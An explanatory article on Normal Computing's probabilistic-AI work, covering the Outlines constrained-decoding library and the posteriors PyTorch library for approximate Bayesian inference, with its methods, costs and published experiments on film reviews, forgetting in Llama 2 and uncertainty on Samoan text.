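# Normal Computing's posteriors library and its probabilistic deep learning software

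## The case for reliable AI in 2023 and the Bayesian ideas behind it

Normal Computing is a New York start-up that develops machine-learning software and experimental computer chips. Since 2023 it has argued that AI systems become more reliable when they can measure their own uncertainty, and in April 2024 it released posteriors, an open-source library meant to make this practical for large neural networks. The idea is much older than the company and comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as having a spread of plausible values.

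Faris Sbahi, the chief executive, founded Normal Computing in 2022 with Antonio Martinez and Matthias Tan. *Normal Computing Corp* (Sbahi, Martinez and Tan, 2025) describes the founders as engineers from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and Google X, its laboratory for experimental projects. *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026) adds Palantir, a data-analysis company. On 13 June 2023 the company announced $8.5 million of seed funding from Celesta Capital, First Spark Ventures and Micron Ventures for AI in "critical enterprise and government applications" (Normal Computing, 2023). According to Clarke, in *Ex-Google engineers' probabilistic, AI startup raises seed funding*, the first applications included underwriting insurance and writing and checking software code.

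Sbahi set out the reasoning in an interview that month, AlleyWatch's *Normal Computing Raises $8.5M for its Generative AI Development Platform*. Large language models had become impressive, but businesses work with information that is incomplete, noisy and always changing. Sbahi's example was an assistant for a financial adviser whose client wants to save for a child's college costs. An ordinary language model might invent a detail or use an outdated one without warning the adviser. Sbahi said a probabilistic model could detect the weak answer and then query a database again or ask a person. The founders had used probabilistic machine learning in production systems at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and expected the benefits to carry over to generative AI. Sbahi gave no figures for the benefits at Alphabet or for those expected in generative AI. Celesta Capital, an investor in the round,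 repeated the argument in *Creating Reliable and Transparent AI* (2023).

In a later, more technical version of this argument, company researcher Sam Duffield wrote in *posteriors* (2024) that neural networks are "often overconfident" and cannot signal that a question lies outside what they have learned. An ordinary network does indicate uncertainty of a kind. A network that sorts reviews into positive and negative outputs a probability for each, and 55% is less confident than 99%. But those probabilities all come from one setting of the parameters. Many other settings may fit the training data about equally well and give quite different probabilities on an unfamiliar input, and the single network's output does not reflect those differences. Duffield's post gives no measurements of overconfidence to support the word "often".

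### Outlines and the form of an answer

The company's first public reliability tool was Outlines, a Python library that forces a language model's output to match a pattern. It used no Bayesian statistics. Rémi Louf and Brandon Willard, then at Normal Computing, created it after they had trouble extracting structured information from the language model GPT-4, according to AI Engineer's *txt (Outlines)*. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to March 2023. A paper on the method followed in July, and the company presented the tool to a wider public in August.

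A program that receives text from a language model usually needs it in an exact format, such as a date or a JSON record (JSON is a standard text format with named fields), and one missing bracket can stop the program. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, and the model usually produces it.

Outlines makes a language model's output fit a required pattern always, rather than usually. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000. At each step the model gives every token a score, the scores become probabilities, and the software draws one token. Before the scores become probabilities, Outlines sets the score of every token that would break the pattern to minus infinity, so that its probability becomes zero. Louf, Klett and Simpson (2023), in *Eliminating hallucinations (fast!) in Large Language Models with Finite State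 Machines*, illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers (digits, a point, more digits) and a toy vocabulary of four tokens, "a", ".", ".2" and "1". At the start only "1" is allowed. After "1", every token except "a" is allowed. If the model then draws ".", only "1" can follow.

Checking 50,000 tokens against the pattern at every step would be far too slow. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, avoid this by converting the pattern into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for which characters lead from one to another. Before generation starts, Outlines goes through the vocabulary and records which tokens are allowed in each state. During generation it only looks up the current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size. Willard and Louf also extend the method to the grammars of programming languages.

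Louf and colleagues could therefore promise output that is "valid 100% of the time". They promised more than that in the title of their post, and an example from the paper shows the difference. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small and already old model, for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth. Without constraints, it produced rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. With a pattern that accepted only "19" and two more digits, it produced 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928. The pattern allowed only a hundred answers, so the model had to spread all of its probability over them and could not output "I don't know". Any reader would have distrusted the rambling answer, but 1952 would look fine in a database even though it is also wrong.

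Much of what the post calls hallucination is a departure from a required format, and in that sense the title is defensible. The post also says that the aim is to make "even a sub-par LLM [large language model] conform to a given specification", and that the method will not enable a model to answer every question.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, with and without Outlines. Outlines raised the share of valid output to 100% for every model, from as low as 78.6%. Content often improved too, because some errors are in the format. Two models had written prices as text where the task needed numbers, and the constraint corrected every case. It could not correct a misunderstanding of the task. When asked to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model produced only the search, with or without the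 constraint, because the required format allowed only one action.

Constraints can also make answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared small models that were only asked for JSON with the same models under a hard constraint, applied through other serving software. With the constraint, valid output rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the right answers in the unconstrained runs were in malformed output that a program could not have used, and the share of answers that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. In a separate calendar test, one model produced valid output every time under both conditions, so malformed output cannot explain why its accuracy dropped from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a correctly formatted booking for 180 minutes. Ray attributes the loss to the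 rigid format, which leaves a small model no room for intermediate working, and recommends letting the model reason freely before applying the format.

The constraint may neither help nor hurt models that already format their output correctly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a change of 0.0 percentage points in the accuracy of tool calls (requests a model sends to other software) for the Llama and Mistral models it tested, whose calls were already all valid.

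Outlines is no longer part of Normal Computing's work. According to its documentation, a separate company, .txt, now maintains it. Louf and Willard founded .txt with Dan Gerlanc, and Tech.eu's *dottxt raises $11.9M to enhance LLM interaction capabilities* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Cohere had publicly said they used its open-source code. By November 2026, .txt's home page, *Does your provider break your tool calls?*, listed more than 70 million downloads. Despite its success, Outlines doesn't address the part of Sbahi's argument about a model detecting its own weak answers. Normal Computing turned to Bayes' theorem for that.

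### Bayes' theorem and the posterior distribution

Write θ for all the parameters of a model and D for the training data. Bayesian learning starts from a prior, p(θ), which states how plausible each setting of the parameters is before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a model with setting θ would give to the data that people actually observed. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

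p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)

The result is the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data. The formula uses ∝, meaning "proportional to", because the products still need rescaling to add up to one.

There is a second form for data that arrive in batches. The posterior distribution from the old data serves as the prior for the new:

p(θ | D, new data) ∝ p(θ | D) × p(new data | θ)

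*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) calls these the offline and online forms. The two give exactly the same answer if the observations are independent given θ.

For example, suppose a coin either lands heads 80% of the time (θ = 0.8) or is fair (θ = 0.5). The prior gives each setting a probability of one half. The coin then lands heads twice.

- All at once, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the biased coin and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the fair one. After rescaling, the biased coin has a probability of 0.72.
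- One toss at a time, the first head raises the biased coin from 0.5 to 0.615, and the second raises it from 0.615 to 0.72.

The online form matters because ordinary training has no equivalent. A network that continues training on new data alone tends to lose what it learned from the old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An exact Bayesian update avoids this because the posterior distribution already contains all the information the old data provided about θ.

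The prediction is an average of the predictions from each setting of the parameters, weighted by the posterior distribution. For the next toss that gives 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.5, or about 0.72. Using only the most probable setting, called the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") estimate, would give 0.8. Ordinary training of a neural network also ends with a single setting. Here, 0.8 is overconfident because it ignores the possibility that the coin is fair after only two tosses. With thousands of tosses the difference would almost disappear, because the posterior distribution would settle on one setting.

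This can't be done exactly for a large network. Rescaling for the coin meant adding two numbers, one for each setting, but for a network it means summing over every possible combination of parameter values. Even with only ten values per parameter, a network with d parameters has 10^d combinations, which is too many to sum long before d reaches the billions.

A natural simplification is to assume that the posterior distribution has the shape of a bell curve. In many dimensions, though, a full bell curve needs a covariance matrix, which records how each parameter varies with every other. Duffield and colleagues note that for d parameters, the memory this matrix needs grows with d², and the running time of the usual operations on it grows with d³. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes per entry, that is nearly 200 million terabytes.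 The traditional alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through possible parameter settings and collects samples from the posterior. It must process the entire training set at every step, as Duffield points out, which makes it prohibitively slow for deep learning. Any Bayesian treatment of a large network is therefore a fairly drastic approximation.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Averaging a model's predictions over many parameter settings also makes it possible to measure how much those predictions disagree, which can't be done with a single setting. This measure supports the claim that a model could flag when its predictions are uncertain.

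The measure starts from entropy, which is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one outcome and largest when it treats all outcomes alike. For a prediction with probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Duffield and colleagues then define three quantities:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction.
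- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies of the individual predictions.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and would remain even with more training data. Duffield's example is a restaurant review that praises the food but criticizes the service, so nobody could be sure how many stars the writer gave. In text generation, it includes the choice between synonyms and the many ways to begin a sentence. Epistemic uncertainty is about the model's parameters, and it shrinks as training data accumulates and the plausible parameter values converge.

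Two models with equal weight and two possible classes are enough to see the split at work.

| Predictions of the two models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99/1 and 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first two rows the averaged prediction is 50/50, so the total is the same, and anyone who saw only the average could not tell them apart. When both models predict 50/50, the case is probably ambiguous, and more training data would not help. More data would help when the models are each nearly certain of opposite answers, because the existing training data did not settle the case. Referring such a case to a person might also help.

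The split does not strictly require Bayes' theorem. As Duffield and colleagues acknowledge, any method that yields a spread of predictions can produce it, including a few separately trained networks. The Bayesian approach adds a principled rule for which settings to average and how much weight to give each.

The third row matters most for hallucinations. Both models are nearly certain and they agree, so epistemic uncertainty is zero whether or not the answer is true. If a falsehood is common in the training data, every plausible setting of the parameters may reproduce it with confidence, and averaging over those settings would not reveal it. Duffield is suitably careful, writing that "in principle, we might hope" to predict hallucinations from epistemic uncertainty. For a large network, success also depends on the approximation, since a few poorly chosen settings can agree where the full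 posterior distribution would not.

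## April 2024: how the posteriors library works

In the launch post for posteriors, dated 16 April 2024, Duffield argued that language models would "hallucinate less" and "understand their own limits" if developers used more computing power to measure uncertainty. Models could also keep learning from new data without forgetting the old, and they would be easier to audit because high uncertainty would flag data unlike anything in the training set. The post's examples covered forgetting and unfamiliar data but did not measure hallucination.

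The library is a set of methods for approximating the posterior distribution in PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build neural networks. It contains no models, so users supply their own network, such as a language model downloaded from Hugging Face (the main site for sharing such models), and pick a method.

### A training run

The example in Normal Computing's *Getting Started* trains a small network of about 51,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The user first writes a function called `log_posterior`. Its inputs are the parameters θ and a minibatch, a small random part of the training data, and its main output is

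(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) + (1/N) log p(θ)

Here n is the number of examples in the minibatch, N is the number in the whole training set, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its correct label. The first term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so most PyTorch users have already written code for it. The second is the logarithm of the prior divided by N.

Training then takes three calls:

1. `build` combines `log_posterior` with settings such as the learning rate into an object called a transform.
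2. `init` turns the network's starting parameters into a state, which stores whatever the method needs from one step to the next.
3. `update` turns the state and one minibatch into a new state. The user repeats this call for every minibatch.

Every method has the same three calls. To switch from variational inference to a sampler, the user replaces `posteriors.vi.diag.build` with `posteriors.sgmcmc.sghmc.build` and adjusts the settings in that line. Switching methods may also require changes elsewhere in the program. A sampler needs extra code to save parameters as it runs. A Laplace approximation needs a model that has already been trained because, according to Normal Computing's *API*, it leaves the parameters unchanged.

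Normal Computing explains in *Constructing Log Posteriors* that dividing by N keeps learning rates usable. The full log posterior is a sum over all N examples, so a learning rate that suits a thousand examples would be far too large for a million. The average stays on the same scale, but it describes the posterior raised to the power 1/N, which is a much flatter distribution. For a bell curve, this multiplies the standard deviation by √N, or about 158 for 25,000 examples. The user corrects for this by setting the temperature, T, to 1/N.

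### The methods and what they cost

A Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the MAP estimate. After ordinary training, one more pass through the data measures how sharply the log posterior curves at that point. The bell curve is narrow for parameters that the data constrain tightly and wide for parameters that barely affect the predictions. The exact curvature matrix, the Hessian, can imply a negative variance, so Duffield and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix, which cannot. They offer two estimates of it. The empirical Fisher averages products of gradients (the slopes of the log probability with respect to the parameters) at the labels in the training data. The Gauss–Newton version, which they generally recommend, averages over the labels the model would predict. With either estimate, the approximation covers only one peak of the posterior, and a neural network's posterior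 may not look much like a bell curve even there.

Variational inference (VI) learns the centre and width of the bell curve directly. Call the curve q(θ). Each update draws parameters from q and adjusts q to reduce the average of

log q(θ) − log p(θ) − log p(D | θ)

This quantity differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between q and the posterior. That constant includes the impossible sum over all parameter settings, so VI never has to compute the sum. VI usually uses one draw from q per update, which takes little compute but gives noisy gradients, and the noise tends to get worse as the number of parameters grows.

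The extended Kalman filter performs a small Bayesian update for each minibatch. It approximates the minibatch's log-likelihood near the current parameters, combines that with the current bell curve, and uses the result, which is always another bell curve, as the prior for the next minibatch. An optional setting, documented for the dense version, widens the curve before each update so that newer data has more influence.

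Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SGMCMC) assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It takes noisy gradient steps on minibatches and saves some of the resulting parameter settings as samples. Classical Markov chain Monte Carlo may keep many thousands of samples, but memory limits a large network to far fewer, so they approximate the posterior only crudely.

| Method | Computation | Numbers stored for d parameters |
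|---|---|---|
| Laplace, diagonal | Ordinary training plus one pass through the data | About 2d |
| VI, diagonal, k draws | Proportional to k × d per update | About 2d |
| Extended Kalman filter, diagonal | As for VI | About 2d |
| SGMCMC, M samples | As for ordinary training per update, but usually more updates | M × d |
| Laplace or VI, dense | Adds steps that grow with d³ | About d² |

"Diagonal" means that the method stores one variance per parameter and ignores how parameters vary together. There is little choice for large networks, because a dense covariance matrix would need too much memory. Even for a film-review classifier with only 2.7 million parameters, which Duffield and colleagues used in one experiment, the dense matrix would take about 29 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, compared with about 11 megabytes for the diagonal.

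A diagonal matrix saves memory but ignores correlations between parameters. Suppose the data determine the sum of two parameters but barely constrain their difference. The true posterior is a long, thin ridge at an angle to both axes. A bell curve with a diagonal matrix can stretch only along the axes, so it misses most of the ridge and understates the uncertainty in each parameter, which the software is meant to measure. Users who train only a small part of the network can still use a dense matrix, since one for 10,000 parameters needs just 400 megabytes.

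The choice of method also affects whether online updating can prevent forgetting. The online form of Bayes' theorem needs the old posterior as a formula that can serve as the next prior. A bell curve provides such a formula, but SGMCMC, the most flexible method in the library, produces only samples and so cannot be used this way. Bell curves may not prevent forgetting either. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth tested common approximations, including VI, Laplace and the simplest SGMCMC sampler, on synthetic regression and image classification, and found strong evidence that these methods forget old data under sequential updates.

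### From optimiser to sampler

That simplest sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Rewritten for an averaged log posterior, the update in Normal Computing's *SGLD* is

new θ = θ + ε × (gradient of log posterior)/N + √(2εT) × noise

where ε is the learning rate and the noise is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve for every parameter.

It takes one substitution to see why T should be 1/N. A classical result about Langevin dynamics, the physics of a particle that rolls downhill while molecules jostle it, says that for a small step δ the update

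new θ = θ + δ × (gradient of log posterior) + √(2δ) × noise

eventually visits parameter settings about as often as the posterior says it should. Setting δ = ε/N gives the library's update with T = 1/N. With T = 0 the noise disappears and what remains is plain gradient ascent, which climbs towards a peak and stops. Temperatures between 0 and 1/N give a distribution narrower than the posterior.

The noise is small in practice. With the film-review experiment's values of ε = 0.1 and N = 25,000, its standard deviation is √(2 × 0.1/25,000), or about 0.0028. But the library's samplers have a default temperature of 1, so a user who averages the log posterior as recommended and forgets to set the temperature gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

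The match with the posterior is exact only as the step shrinks to zero. Take a single parameter whose posterior is a bell curve with variance s². Even with the full gradient, working through the update shows that the sampler settles at a variance of

s² / (1 − δ/(2s²))

A step of δ = 0.1s² makes the variance about 5% too large, and δ = s² doubles it. Minibatches also add noise, because each one gives a slightly different gradient. In the film-review experiment, with 32 reviews per minibatch, this minibatch noise exceeds the noise added deliberately for any parameter whose gradient has a standard deviation above 0.16 across reviews.

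The standard remedy is to reduce the learning rate ε during the run. The accidental noise in each step shrinks in proportion to ε and the deliberate noise only in proportion to √ε, so the deliberate noise eventually dominates. But the sampler explores slowly when the steps are small. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, used a schedule that reduces the step to about 2% of its starting size after 1,000 updates. Duffield and colleagues acknowledge that many practitioners keep the rate constant and accept the bias, and they did the same in the film-review experiment.

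Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds a momentum m, so that the parameters keep some of their speed from one step to the next. In its simplest form the update is

new θ = θ + ε × m

new m = (1 − εα) × m + ε × (gradient of log posterior)/N + √(2εTα) × noise

where α is a friction coefficient. At T = 0 this is gradient descent with momentum, the workhorse of ordinary training. The film-review experiment used α = 1, so each step kept 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 of the old momentum, which happens to be the usual setting in ordinary training as well. Sampling from the posterior therefore costs about as much per step as optimising, and a developer with a working training setup has little to change.

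The link between samplers and optimisers does not always hold. Adam, a popular optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size, does not fit the general equation from which Duffield and colleagues derive their samplers, so adding noise to it does not produce a valid sampler. The link also fails for the Nosé–Hoover thermostat, a sampler that adjusts its friction automatically. In Normal Computing's *SGNHT*, the friction changes at each step in proportion to the average squared momentum minus the temperature T, so it rises when the parameters move too fast for the temperature and falls when they move too slowly. At T = 0 this difference can never be negative, so the friction can only grow and the method fails as an optimiser.

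### Parallel SGHMC

A deep ensemble is a simple and widely used way to get a spread of predictions. The developer trains several copies of a network from different random seeds and averages their predictions. Each copy is trained with an optimiser, which in the terms above is a sampler at T = 0. Duffield and colleagues propose setting T = 1/N for every copy, which restores the noise, and keeping the final parameters of each run. They call this parallel SGMCMC, or parallel SGHMC when the sampler is SGHMC.

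Normal Computing compares three methods on a posterior with two parameters and two separate peaks. A deep ensemble finds both peaks, but its members gather at the tops, so they don't capture the widths. A single long SGHMC run maps the width of one peak well but rarely crosses to the other. Parallel SGHMC covers both peaks and their widths.

In theory, parallel SGHMC converges to the true posterior, unlike an ordinary deep ensemble. The theory assumes that every run lasts long enough that its starting point no longer matters. If one peak holds 90% of the probability but half the runs start near the other and none crosses, half the final samples will come from a peak that should supply only a tenth of them. An ordinary ensemble has the same problem, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.0028 may do little to solve it in a large network. Duffield and colleagues point out that the added noise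 becomes very small with a lot of data, so existing deep ensembles already approximate the posterior with a small bias. This similarity makes parallel SGHMC easy to adopt for anyone who already trains an ensemble, but it also limits the improvement to expect. Both methods require several training runs and enough memory for every copy of the network.

### Limits and later additions

The most important method missing from posteriors is probably K-FAC, a compromise between a diagonal and a dense covariance. K-FAC handles each layer of a network separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means storing 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. But K-FAC depends on the structure of the layers, while posteriors treats the network as an arbitrary function of its parameters. Duffield and colleagues called a flexible version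 of K-FAC a high priority. The index in Normal Computing's documentation doesn't list such a version, although it also omits some methods that the library does have.

The library has no built-in checks of whether a sampler has run long enough, so users have to turn to Pyro, an older PyTorch library for probabilistic models, for those. It also has no `fit` function that trains a model in one call, because Duffield and colleagues prefer a loop that the user can see and change. That choice suits researchers more than the businesses in Sbahi's examples. A developer who only wants a warning when an answer is doubtful must write the training loop, choose the temperature and judge convergence.

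The releases since the launch have been modest. Version 0.0.2 only fixed the packaging, according to the release notes on Safety CLI, a software-security service. Duffield published version 0.0.5 in November 2024, and Duffield's package page listed version 0.1.2 in May 2026. Beyond the methods in the index, the documentation now covers a Laplace approximation based on the exact Hessian, which Normal Computing's *Laplace Dense Hessian* warns can produce invalid variances. Normal Computing's *BAOA* describes another addition, a relative of SGHMC that splits each parameter move into two halves, one before the noise and one after, and still needs only one gradient per step.

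The newest addition, Normal Computing's *SGLRW*, changes the simplest sampler more radically. Every parameter moves by the same fixed distance at each step, up or down, and the gradient affects only the probability of each direction, so one unusual minibatch can't move the parameters far. Mensch and colleagues, some of whom work at Normal Computing, developed the method and ran their experiments in posteriors. When they made the gradient noise extreme, SGLD failed but SGLRW remained stable. Very large gradients would push a probability above 1, so the code caps them, which can introduce bias. The idea comes from *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) and was partly meant for specialised hardware, where up-or-down moves are easy to generate.

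### Other libraries

At the launch, Duffield praised several existing tools but wrote that none met all the criteria behind posteriors. Duffield and colleagues later reduced these to five. A library should work with other PyTorch tools, accept new methods and any likelihood, scale to large datasets through minibatches, and let users swap methods easily. It should also be functional, meaning that its code passes parameters explicitly from step to step, as in the mathematics.

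The closest rivals in 2024 each missed something:

- Laplace, a PyTorch library, covers one family of approximations and has regression and classification built in as the only tasks.
- Fortuna, from Amazon, offers VI, Laplace, deep ensembles and SGHMC. As Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fortuna*, it also has conformal prediction, which produces ranges of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. But it runs on JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, and also handles only regression and classification.
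- BlackJAX inspired the functional design of posteriors. It too runs on JAX, and it is mainly for methods that use the full dataset at every step.
- Pyro runs on PyTorch and handles a wide range of models. Duffield and colleagues object that it is "more heavyweight" and harder to combine with existing code, which is a judgement rather than a missing feature.

Samplers built for minibatches also existed before posteriors. Ecosyste.ms lists twelve in SGMCMCJax, an earlier library that, as its name suggests, also runs on JAX. The claim therefore holds, but largely because it is limited to PyTorch. That limit is reasonable, since most of the popular pre-trained models on Hugging Face use PyTorch.

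Torch-Uncertainty is a stronger competitor. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a PyTorch library with SGLD, SGHMC, VI, Laplace approximations and six kinds of ensemble. Users can combine these methods, for instance in an ensemble of Laplace approximations. The library also includes 26 measures of performance and 27 datasets, whereas posteriors leaves evaluation to the user. Duffield had described posteriors as a "one-stop shop", but by late 2025 that description fitted Torch-Uncertainty better. However, Torch-Uncertainty's ready-made routines cover only classification, regression and two image tasks, not text generation. Lafage and colleagues, too, call their library the first of its kind, by their own criteria, and they leave posteriors out of their comparison.

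Weyrauch, Heyen and colleagues (2026) designed *torch_blue* for people with little or no Bayesian training. The library offers only VI, though with more choice in the shape of the approximation than posteriors, and the user builds a network from Bayesian layers that closely resemble PyTorch's own. They write that developers do not currently scale Bayesian networks to very large models, and that doing so is not a primary target of theirs. With posteriors, the user can keep an existing language model as it is and wrap it in a function. Even so, when Duffield and colleagues applied parallel SGHMC to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they trained only 218 million of its parameters.

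## June 2024 to April 2025: what the published experiments found

Duffield and colleagues posted their posteriors paper as a preprint in June 2024 and presented it in April 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Its experiments test three of the benefits promised at the launch: better predictions, less forgetting, and warnings about unfamiliar input. Two of the experiments use Llama 2 and Llama 3, open language models from 2023 and 2024 that are now much less capable than the best models.

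Duffield and colleagues also checked that their samplers work. They fitted a model with eight parameters to 768 medical records, which is a small enough problem that Pyro can sample the posterior very accurately. The SGHMC sampler in posteriors gave nearly the same distribution, with an error score of 2.69 against Pyro's 2.68, and took about 14 seconds against 15. This makes a serious bug unlikely, but it is weak evidence of how well the samplers work on models with millions of parameters.

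### Film reviews and the cold posterior effect

To compare the methods, Duffield and colleagues trained a network of 2.7 million parameters to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They used 25,000 reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing, and ran each method with five random seeds. They compared the methods by their loss on the test reviews, which penalizes confident mistakes most.

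With a suitable temperature, VI and SGHMC clearly beat the MAP estimate. Training without a prior overfitted badly and did much worse than MAP. The plain Laplace approximation also did badly, although it starts from the same MAP estimate. Its predictions improved when the experimenters replaced the network with a linear approximation around that estimate, in which changes in the output are proportional to changes in the parameters. The same replacement made VI worse, and Duffield and colleagues suggest this is because VI had fitted its bell curve to the original network rather than to the linear approximation.

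The better predictions took more computation. The MAP estimate took 30 passes through the training data, while a single SGHMC chain took 60 and produced 27 samples. Parallel SGHMC used groups of 15 networks, each trained for 30 passes, or 450 passes per group, and did only slightly better than the single chain. On this task, the single chain therefore gave most of the benefit for about twice the computation of the MAP estimate. The five parallel groups overlap because they were drawn from a pool of only 35 networks, so the error bars for parallel SGHMC would probably have been wider with independent groups.

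The experiment's main subject was the cold posterior effect, the repeated finding that posteriors predict better when their temperature is set below the correct value. The library's temperature setting, whose correct value is 1/N, applies to the bell-curve methods as well as to the samplers. Halving the temperature from that value squares the posterior and rescales it, which halves the variance of a bell curve. If the prior and the likelihood are right, this should not improve predictions on average, because it discards uncertainty that the data justify. The effect therefore looked like evidence against the whole Bayesian approach. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, discussed an early paper on the effect. The post's author found it hard to tell whether Bayesian prediction itself was at fault, since nobody can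 sample exactly from the posterior of a deep network.

The results on film reviews suggest that the approximations cause the effect. It was strong for Laplace and VI, which force the posterior into a bell curve, and very mild for SGHMC, which does not. This could happen if a badly shaped bell curve gives too much weight to parameter settings that predict poorly, since narrowing the curve would remove many of them. One small network on one dataset isn't enough to confirm this, but Duffield and colleagues note that earlier work reached the same conclusion using sampling that took far more compute. The methods in the library that need the least compute therefore need the most tuning, since developers have to find the best temperature for VI or Laplace by trial and error.

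Parallel SGHMC performed worse as the temperature fell further towards zero, where it becomes an ordinary deep ensemble. This is the paper's only evidence that the added noise is useful in itself, and it comes from the small network, not a language model.

### Training on one book after another

The forgetting experiment used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but Duffield and colleagues trained only about 200,000 parameters. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the experiment's rank of 8, the correction has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters, while the full matrix has nearly 17 million. Corrections to three such matrices in the last layer have 196,608 parameters in total. The Laplace approximation takes little compute at that size, and they used the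 diagonal kind.

The model read one book after another, without returning to earlier ones. After each book, the Laplace approximation gives a bell curve with a centre θ* and, for each parameter, a precision λ, which is one divided by the variance. That curve is the prior for the next book. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so the next round of training minimises

loss on the new book + ½ Σ λᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

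The second term acts like a spring on each parameter, pulling it back to its old value. The spring is stiff if the parameter mattered for the old book. If the stiffness, λ, is 100, moving the parameter by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss. If λ is 1, the same move adds only 0.005, so the parameter can change more easily to fit the new book. After training on the new book, the software computes a new centre, updates the stiffness of the springs, and repeats the process with the next book.

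The experiment tested whether the library makes this existing method practical for a large language model. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) had already used a Laplace posterior as the next task's prior, and an even earlier method, elastic weight consolidation, added a separate penalty for every past task.

Duffield and colleagues selected twenty books, each published in 1900 or later and between 100,000 and 1 million tokens long, and held back the last 15% of each for testing. They report that a run over all twenty takes about six hours on one A100, a data-centre chip. But the published curves cover only four episodes of one book each.

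In those curves, a model trained the ordinary way quickly gets worse on the first book as it trains on the others. With the Laplace penalty, the loss on that book stays low, as does the average loss over all the books used so far. A third model, trained on all the books at once, indicates the lowest loss achievable with so few trainable parameters.

The contrast is convincing, but ordinary training is a weak baseline. The experiment does not include a run that penalizes changes to every parameter equally, which would have shown whether the Bayesian weighting matters or whether any penalty would do. It also does not test the obvious practical alternative of mixing a few old pages into the new training data. In the launch post, Duffield described the Laplace approximation as "very simple and somewhat crude", with room for improvement.

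*Uncertainty quantification with PyTorch*, an ICLR poster by Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, states that exact Bayesian updating does not forget, in the sense that it values the first and last observations equally. A model updated this way can still get worse at its first task. Suppose a model has one parameter, an average, and is fitted to a batch of readings near 0 and then to an equally large batch near 10. Exact updating puts the average at about 5 in either order, so the model now predicts the first batch badly. If the second batch is ten times as large as the first, the average moves to about 9.1.

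*On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) describes how a model that doesn't fit the world can forget despite exact inference, and how tasks of unequal size can also cause forgetting. The book lengths in the Llama 2 experiment could differ by a factor of ten. The paper also reports that sequential Bayesian inference is very difficult in practice, even for small networks on simple problems, which agrees with the forgetting that Pituk and colleagues measured. The results from four books suggest that a penalty on a small set of LoRA parameters can help for a while, but they do not outweigh those findings.

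### Unfamiliar languages

For the launch, Duffield trained several Bayesian methods on English restaurant reviews from Yelp and then tested them on Spanish ones. Epistemic uncertainty rose on the Spanish reviews.

The paper repeats the idea with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Duffield and colleagues trained only the last of its 32 layers, which has 218 million parameters, on science textbooks. They trained ten copies with parallel SGHMC and compared them with one copy trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For the test, they used 100 scientific statements in English that ChatGPT wrote and they checked by hand. They removed the last word of each statement and measured the model's uncertainty about it, then did the same with Samoan translations.

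The score for this test is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Model | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English | Loss on Samoan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without extra training | 0.62 | – | 4.68 | 11.41 |
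| SGD | 0.80 | – | 4.20 | 9.87 |
| Single SGHMC chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 | 9.98 |
| Parallel SGHMC, ten members | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 | 9.83 |

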